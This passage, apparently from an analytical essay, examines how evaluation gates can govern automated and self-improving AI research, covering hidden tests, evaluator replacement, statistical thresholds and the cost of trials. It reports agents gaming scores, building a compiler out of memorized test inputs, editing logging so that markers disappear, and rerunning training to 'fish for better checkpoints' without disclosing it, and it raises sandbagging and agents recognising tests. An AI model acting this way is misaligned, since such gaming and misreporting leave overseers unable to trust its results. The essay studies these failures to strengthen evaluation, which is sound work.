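AIDE² offers some evidence that hidden tests help. The agents could see one score while they worked, but the system used separate data to decide whether to accept each version. About a quarter of the graded versions that it rejected had beaten the incumbent on the visible score. A gate that used the visible score would have accepted these versions, though some were probably lucky.

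*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between results on visible and hidden tests for 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features in ways the written specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

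The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the pass rate of one coding agent, Claude Code, was 43–48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search method. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. More search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and in the worst tenth of runs the gap often grew.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since an honest programmer can also write two features that work separately and fail together. The result still matters for gates because the visible score was wrong either way. It also shows that a hidden test should be a different kind of test from the visible ones. Holding back a random half of the single-feature tests would have exposed the memorized answers but missed most features that don't work together.

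An agent can game a score even when the answers are hidden from it. Anthropic removed all the labels from an AI research agent's environment and had it submit its predictions to a remote server that returned only a score. The agent still gamed the score, and unlimited submissions made this worse. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of search.

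Hamm and Zhang recommend releasing only the gate's decision, which protects well against a proposer that gradually adapts to particular questions. But under this rule the gate would still have accepted the edit that removed the markers, because that edit required no knowledge of the questions.

### Independent re-runs and human audit

Repeating the same test on another machine can catch a lucky result or a manipulated record. It wouldn't have caught the false speed-ups, because those kernels did run fast in the timing test. The researchers found them by testing the same claim in a different way, in conditions closer to real use. A gate could add such a test for the few candidates that pass its less compute-intensive tests. But if this second test decides every acceptance, the search will start to favour candidates that exploit it too.

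Reading the code is the most direct way to find a trick that nobody expected, and it would quickly expose a compiler made of memorized answers. But the reference solution for the largest SpecBench task is about 110,000 lines long, and a reviewer couldn't check that much code for every candidate. Srikanth and colleagues say that their improved agents are hard to interpret and that they can't tell which parts of the code improve performance. Reviewers could look first at sudden jumps in the score and at any edit to logging or evaluation code, which would have led them to the missing markers. None of these studies measured how often human reviewers catch gaming, so we don't know how much protection an audit provides.

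### Replacing the evaluator

A fixed evaluator is easier to protect, but it may stop being useful if an agent reaches the top of the benchmark. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves its evaluators along with the agents they judge.

The system divides its search into periods. During each one, a single frozen evaluator grades every agent, so the standard doesn't change while agents compete. Meanwhile, the search also produces challengers to the evaluator and scores them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the system does the following:

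1. It compares the current evaluator with the challengers on the fixed set, using a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy.
2. It installs the evaluator with the highest estimate, and keeps the current one if there is a tie.
3. If it has changed the evaluator, it erases every score that depended on the old one, because those scores reflect a different standard.

The cautious estimate is a low percentile of the range of accuracies that fit the results. At the 5th percentile, an evaluator that gets 80 of 100 examples right has an estimate of about 72%. A challenger that gets 17 of 20 right has a higher raw score, 85%, but an estimate of only 67%, so it doesn't replace the current evaluator.

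If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the evaluator's true accuracy $Q$ on the fixed set, then choosing the highest estimate guarantees that

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

With errors of up to five points, the new evaluator could be as much as ten points worse than the old one. Erasing scores also creates extra work, which the system limits by making each period longer than the last and by regrading old agents only when the search returns to them. If the total number of evaluations doubles between replacements, regrading takes at most twice the original budget.

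On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, Iacob and colleagues ran a search that used both the benchmark's own tests and a code reviewer that changed during the search. The best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators. For paper writing, the share of papers accepted by a panel of four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 38.8% at about the same search cost. One of those reviewers came from the new system, but the share still rose from about 26% to 42% when it was excluded. No human reviewers saw the papers, so the gain could partly reflect skill at getting papers past AI reviewers.

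The fixed-evaluator search had produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, the new system collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, around 30%, and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

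Iacob and colleagues describe this reviewer as equally strict with both kinds of paper. That would follow if the two kinds were equally good, but nobody measured their quality independently. Rewarding a reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers could also teach it to recognise their style. The reviewer was also too strict by human standards, since it accepted only 32% of the papers in the labelled set and people had accepted half.

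The fixed examples keep the evaluators from drifting towards whatever the agents produce. An evaluator can't replace another just because the agents score well under it. But if the human labels are biased, the rule will favour evaluators with the same bias. The rule also can't be used until people have labelled enough examples.

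## Whether these gates could govern automated AI research

Most of the gates described so far select between versions of one program. If AI agents take over AI research, gates will also have to select which findings to build on, as some already do on a small scale. These findings could include a new optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) or a rewrite of the research agent itself.

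### Three gates in use

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a short program that lets an agent experiment overnight on a small language model. The agent edits one file, which contains the network's design and training settings, and then trains the model for exactly five minutes. It keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better than before, and discards it otherwise. The agent may not change the file that prepares the data and calculates the score. It runs about a hundred experiments in a night.

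This gate keeps a candidate if it beats the best score so far, but it trains each candidate only once, and two runs of the same code rarely end with the same score. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and none of them has any effect. The first edit beats the starting score half the time, the second beats both earlier scores a third of the time, and so on. On average, the agent will accept about four edits as improvements, and the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the starting code's average. Rerunning the final version a few times would reveal that it is no better than the starting code.

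The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has a stricter rule. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. The loss measures how badly the model predicts held-out web text. Because it varies from run to run, the rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough runs to show, at $p < 0.01$, that the average is no higher than 3.28. Ten runs that average 3.2785 with a standard deviation of 0.0015 would pass ($p \approx 0.006$), but four runs with the same average and standard deviation would fail ($p \approx 0.07$).

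That test doesn't account for how many ideas a contestant tried first. Among 100 variants whose true average is exactly 3.28, about one will pass by luck. According to *Record Submissions*, OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest adds a margin, so a new record must beat the leader by at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss) as well as reach $p < 0.01$.

The speedrun is good evidence that a simple rule can support a long series of small improvements. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that training took 45 minutes in early 2024 and 3 minutes by January 2025. In May 2026, djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* reported a time of 81.2 seconds, about 33 times faster than at the start. For that record, improved attention layers allowed 30 fewer training steps, which saved 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. An earlier update to the timing rules had moved one record by almost four seconds, so gains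 this small are meaningful only if the measurement stays the same.

AIDE² applies a gate to the research agent. In its eight-day run, an outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of an inner agent's code. The system tested each working version on the same research tasks with the same budget, and kept it if its average score on hidden data was the best so far. It accepted seven versions, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

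Seven acceptances may sound like strong evidence of progress. But by the same calculation as for the overnight agent, this rule would accept about four of 99 equally good candidates, give or take two. Two repeat runs accepted two and four. The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that never affected selection, on which Srikanth and colleagues compared the agents:

| Agent | Programming contests | Machine learning contests | Research code | Weather model |
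|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Accepted at round 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Accepted at round 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Built by people | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

By round 47 the agent had improved by more than two and a half standard errors on every benchmark. The gate accepted two more versions after that, but the agent clearly improved further only on the programming contests. Its score changes on the other three benchmarks were within the noise.

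The final agent also contains a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs and found that the rule had never changed a choice. A gate accepts or rejects a whole rewrite, so useless parts can get through along with useful ones.

### How far agents have got

A gate can only choose among the candidates that agents produce, and agents still achieve only modest results on open research problems. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports on 13 leading models and 45 tasks from AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Each task starts from a working baseline and allows up to 12 hours on an H100. A hidden test then measures the share of the gap the agent has closed between the baseline score and the best conceivable score. If the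 baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 remaining points, or 71%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They attribute the failures partly to agents stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and trying shortcuts.

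These figures measure progress toward the best conceivable score, which is sometimes unreachable, so closing 30% of the gap doesn't make an agent 30% as good as a human researcher. If a pre-training task counts zero loss as perfect, an agent that lowered the loss from 3.28 to 3.08 would close only 6% of the gap, even though that would be a very large improvement by speedrun standards. The scores are more useful for comparing models. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9% of the gap.

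The research group Epoch AI set a harder test, InnovationEval, in which an agent has to invent a training method as good as one from a human paper it has never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Fable 5, given 3,000 GPU-hours, produced a method that didn't improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same compute, produced one that achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. At equal training time, the part of its gain that came from the method was 15%.

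Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns. If an agent makes ten identical runs and reports the best, the reported score will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than the method's average score. A gate can prevent this by making its own runs and counting all of them, but not by relying on the agent's report.

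InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, and newer models have replaced both agents. GPT-6 Astra later scored higher but had probably memorized the paper, and it still fell short of the original result.

Agents do much better when trials are short and the goal is a single number. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun where the aim is to reach the target loss in the fewest steps. Only the optimizer and related settings may change. Fable 5's best result after its first 24 hours was 3,010 steps, which it later cut to 2,726. Prime Intellect says a result has to exceed a statistical noise threshold, to stop contestants from picking lucky random seeds.

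People still take part in most decisions inside companies. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In that article, the term includes AI that helps human scientists design and debug new models. Self-improvement in this sense could be a major factor without significantly accelerating progress if AI's help has mostly offset the growing difficulty of the research.

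### When one observation is a training run

A gate could govern automated AI research only if trials took few enough resources to repeat, small trials predicted the results of large ones, the score measured what matters, and the evaluator could judge a candidate that might be more capable than itself.

The cost of trials is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose the gate compares two training procedures by running them in pairs, with the same data and random seed. Let $d$ be the true gain divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences. To accept an equal candidate 5% of the time and a better one 80% of the time, the gate needs about

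$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

pairs. A gain of half a standard deviation ($d = 0.5$) takes about 25 pairs, or 50 training runs. A gain half that size takes about 99 pairs, or 198 runs. The same number of pairs can be cheap or impossibly expensive, depending on what one run is:

| One run | GPU-hours per run | 25 pairs | 99 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch experiment | 0.08 | 4 | 17 |
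| NanoGPT speedrun, May 2026 | 0.18 | 9 | 36 |
| Attempt at one of the longest RSI Bench tasks | 12 | 600 | 2,400 |
| InnovationEval project | 3,000 | 150,000 | 594,000 |

The first two rows compare ways of training a model, and the last two compare research agents. Even in the first row, a reliable test would limit an overnight agent to two ideas instead of a hundred.

The 5% error rate may also be too loose. If one idea in ten is a real improvement of this size, about 36% of the ideas that pass will be useless. Lowering the error rate to 1% reduces that share to about 10% but requires 41 pairs instead of 25.

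A pipeline can avoid some of these runs. If it has already run the incumbent many times, it can compare each candidate with the stored average. Then 13 new runs are enough instead of 50, provided that sharing a seed doesn't make two runs any more alike. The stored average should come from fresh runs, though, because the runs that got the incumbent accepted were probably lucky. Stopping early when the result is clear also saves runs.

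Another option is to test several changes together. Four changes that each gain a quarter of a standard deviation would need 99 pairs each if tested separately, but only about seven pairs in total if tested together, provided their effects add up. However, a harmful change could be accepted along with three good ones.

### Expensive tests that decide little

Testing can use more computation than the work itself, even when nobody trains a model. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this in agents that improve their own notes, skills or control code while working through a series of software and command-line tasks. The "tax" is the number of tokens spent on self-improvement, whether or not the agent keeps the result. The table shows averages and totals over two language models and two sets of tasks:

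| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens (billions) | Share of the tax spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 | – |
| Short note, never tested | 59.2% | 0.95 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2.73 | 93.6% |

The short note is at most 2,048 tokens long, and the agent revises it after failures and uses the new version without testing it first. It did at least as well as the three methods that test their candidates, and used about a third as many tokens. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old candidates, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves. More than half of Meta-Harness's overhead went to candidates that no later task used.

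This result is limited evidence against gates in general, because the gates tested were poor. Meta-Harness and EvoSkill used only the last two or four tasks to choose between versions. With four tasks, a single lucky answer changes the score by 25 percentage points, so even repeated runs of the agent could hardly distinguish a good candidate from a bad one. The note's advantage in accuracy was also small. It beat Meta-Harness by one task out of 89 in one setting and by three out of 105 in another.

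The study does support skipping the test when a mistake is easy to correct. A bad note lasts until the next revision, and all the revisions together took less than 0.4% of the agent's tokens. A pipeline that trains its next model on the current one's output can't undo a mistake so easily.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

No company will repeat a full-size training run 50 times to test one idea, but 50 runs at a thousandth of the compute each would use only 5% as much compute as one full run. The amount of compute a pre-training gate needs therefore depends on how well small runs predict large ones.

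Small models often predict a large model's loss well. Researchers have found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as compute increases, so they can fit the curve to a series of small models and extend it to a large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues scaled networks in a way that keeps the best learning rate nearly the same at every size. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion parameters. The large model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the pre-training.

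Speedrun contestants adopted an optimizer called Muon in 2024, when it had been tried only on small models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon needed about half the compute of the standard optimizer in much larger models, but only after they added a penalty on large weights and adjusted the size of its updates. The small runs had correctly identified an improvement, but they hadn't shown that using it at scale would require these changes.

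Other improvements barely show up in small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Removing innovations one at a time from small models explained less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later analysis of the speedrun, notes that a contest with a fixed model size can't capture such effects.

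A gate that relies on small test runs can reject a procedure that would be better at larger scale. As an invented example, suppose the part of the loss that training can still reduce is $C^{-0.05}$ for the incumbent procedure and $1.02\,C^{-0.06}$ for the candidate, where $C$ is compute relative to a small test run. At $C = 1$ the candidate is 2% worse, so the gate rejects it, and repeating the test would only make the rejection more certain. At ten times the compute the candidate is slightly better, and at 10,000 times it is 7% better.

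Testing at two or three sizes would show the trend, but it would require some larger runs. This is practical for changes that affect loss smoothly, but it doesn't catch faults that first appear at full size. It also doesn't cover particular skills, some of which the GPT-4 report describes as hard to predict.

A fixed time limit can distort the result too. Autoresearch finds the best model that a given computer can train in five minutes, and Karpathy warns that results from different hardware aren't comparable. A change that makes the model learn faster at first will pass, even if it would do worse after a week of training. Population-based training has the same weakness.

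### Whether the score covers what matters

Sol's result in InnovationEval is a simple example of a score that leaves something out. Its method achieved 35% of the human gain when training time was ignored and 15% when it was counted. The evaluators could easily correct the score because they knew that training time mattered and could measure it.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, considers public contests especially useful evidence about automated research when the task resembles real AI development, there is a long record of human progress, and agents compete under similar conditions. The speedrun meets these conditions unusually well, but it measures only one thing. Research also requires deciding which questions are worth asking and whether an explanation is right. In InnovationEval, the agents described their mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely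 acknowledged the earlier methods they had copied. No loss score would have shown this, and people had to check every result.

Making even a narrow measure trustworthy takes a lot of work. RSI Bench received hundreds of proposed tasks and has so far accepted 45. Each accepted task had to pass eight checks. One check is that a submission that changes nothing must be marked invalid. In another, the organizers rerun the baseline to see how much its score varies. Agents also try to break the grader instead of solving the task, a model reads the record of every trial for rule-breaking, and two researchers review the task. If a task is changed later, the checks must be repeated.

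Those checks make it harder to cheat at the listed tasks, but they don't cover anything missing from the list. For an agent that will train other models, the missing requirements include honesty and staying within its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly failed OpenAI's tests of these, despite its greater capability. A gate can set a separate minimum score for each such requirement, as long as someone can measure it.

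### Trusting a successor one can't predict

The hardest condition concerns the evaluator, which may have to judge a successor smarter than itself. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses an agent deciding whether to build such a successor. If the agent could predict everything the successor would do, it would already be as smart. So it can't approve the successor by checking each future decision, and has to rely on general reasons to expect those decisions to be good.

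They examined this problem for agents that use formal proofs, and found that even trusting an equal is difficult. Suppose an agent reasons in a mathematical theory $T$, and its successor will take an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent needs to prove that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe:

$$T \vdash \big(\text{“}T\text{ proves that } a \text{ is safe”} \rightarrow a \text{ is safe}\big) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

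Löb's theorem rules this out. If $T$ proves that statement for some action $a$, then $T$ also proves that $a$ is safe. A theory that proved the statement for every action would therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent can avoid the problem by requiring the successor to use a weaker theory, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, and the gates in use today don't. They avoid the problem by measuring results, which lets a simple evaluator judge a very able candidate when the outcome is easy to check. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator could count a candidate's wins without understanding its moves, and the speedrun's timer works equally well whether a person or a far more capable AI wrote the code.

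That reply is convincing for Go and for training speed, but it has two limits. Some outcomes take an expert to judge, such as whether a proposed safety method would work on models that don't exist yet. And a sample of past tasks is good evidence about future ones only if the candidate behaves the same way on both. A more capable successor will get longer and less familiar tasks, and it may recognize that it is being tested. It could also do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

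An evaluator that is weaker than the candidate can still have advantages over it. The evaluator can see the code before the candidate runs, repeat the same situation many times, and control which information the candidate gets. These advantages help more against a candidate that makes mistakes than against one that is trying to pass.

### A better model or a better improver

If a research agent adds one point to a model's score in every round, the model gains 20 points in 20 rounds. If each round also makes the agent 10% better at finding the next improvement, the model gains about 57 points. Most predictions of rapid self-improvement rely on this compounding, but nearly all gates test only the model's score or the agent's skill at its ordinary tasks.

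In AIDE²'s main run, the inner agent got better at research tasks, but the human-built agent proposed every rewrite of it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that repeated optimization alone doesn't establish recursive improvement. It concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliably accelerating progress.

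*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of that system, presents the system's key assumption more confidently, treating it as established that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. The system did score lower when the original agent wrote every edit, which gives the assumption some support. But a gate that relies on this assumption will accept a good programmer that is bad at choosing what to change.

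Srikanth and colleagues tested the difference directly in what they call an ignition test. Two outer agents, the human-built one and the version accepted at round 47, each tried to improve the same inner agent over 50 rounds, with three runs apiece. The final scores averaged 0.782 and 0.780. The self-improved agent reached roughly its final level after 20 rounds, while the human-built one took about 40, but three runs are too few to rule out luck.

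Each observation in a conclusive test would be a complete improvement run. A run of fifty rounds takes about four days at the speed of the original, so 25 pairs of runs would take 200 days, or four days with 50 copies of the whole system running at once. Srikanth and colleagues call such a test prohibitively costly. A developer who wants to know whether self-improvement is accelerating will probably have to decide on much weaker evidence than a gate would require for an ordinary change to the model.

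### Will testing keep up?

The case for optimism is strongest where research also reduces the computing needed to test its results. Speedrun contestants have cut the computing needed for each trial by a factor of about 33 since early 2024. Because the number of runs needed to detect a gain grows with the inverse square of its size, the same amount of computing can now detect a gain nearly six times smaller. A gate that limits errors over a whole series of attempts also needs only modestly more evidence at the fortieth attempt than at the first. AI agents can write tests and inspect code as well as propose changes, so a company that automates its research could automate much of the checking too.

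However, the gains also shrink as the easy improvements run out, as Stockfish's developers have found. Companies tend to spend the compute they save on larger models, so the final trial still takes at least as much compute. Agents may also propose changes faster than anyone can test them. Testing a thousand ideas a day at the modest standard above takes 50,000 runs, and screening them first with a smaller test loses some of the good ones. These are all limits on compute, though, and a pipeline can leave out any idea it lacks the compute to test, although this slows progress.

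Gradual change in something that no test measures is more dangerous. Suppose an agent misreports 1% of its results, and each accepted rewrite multiplies that rate by 1.02. No test of one rewrite could detect the difference, but after 100 acceptances the agent would misreport more than 7%. An occasional audit against the original version would easily find this if the auditors thought to measure misreporting and didn't rely on the agent's own records.
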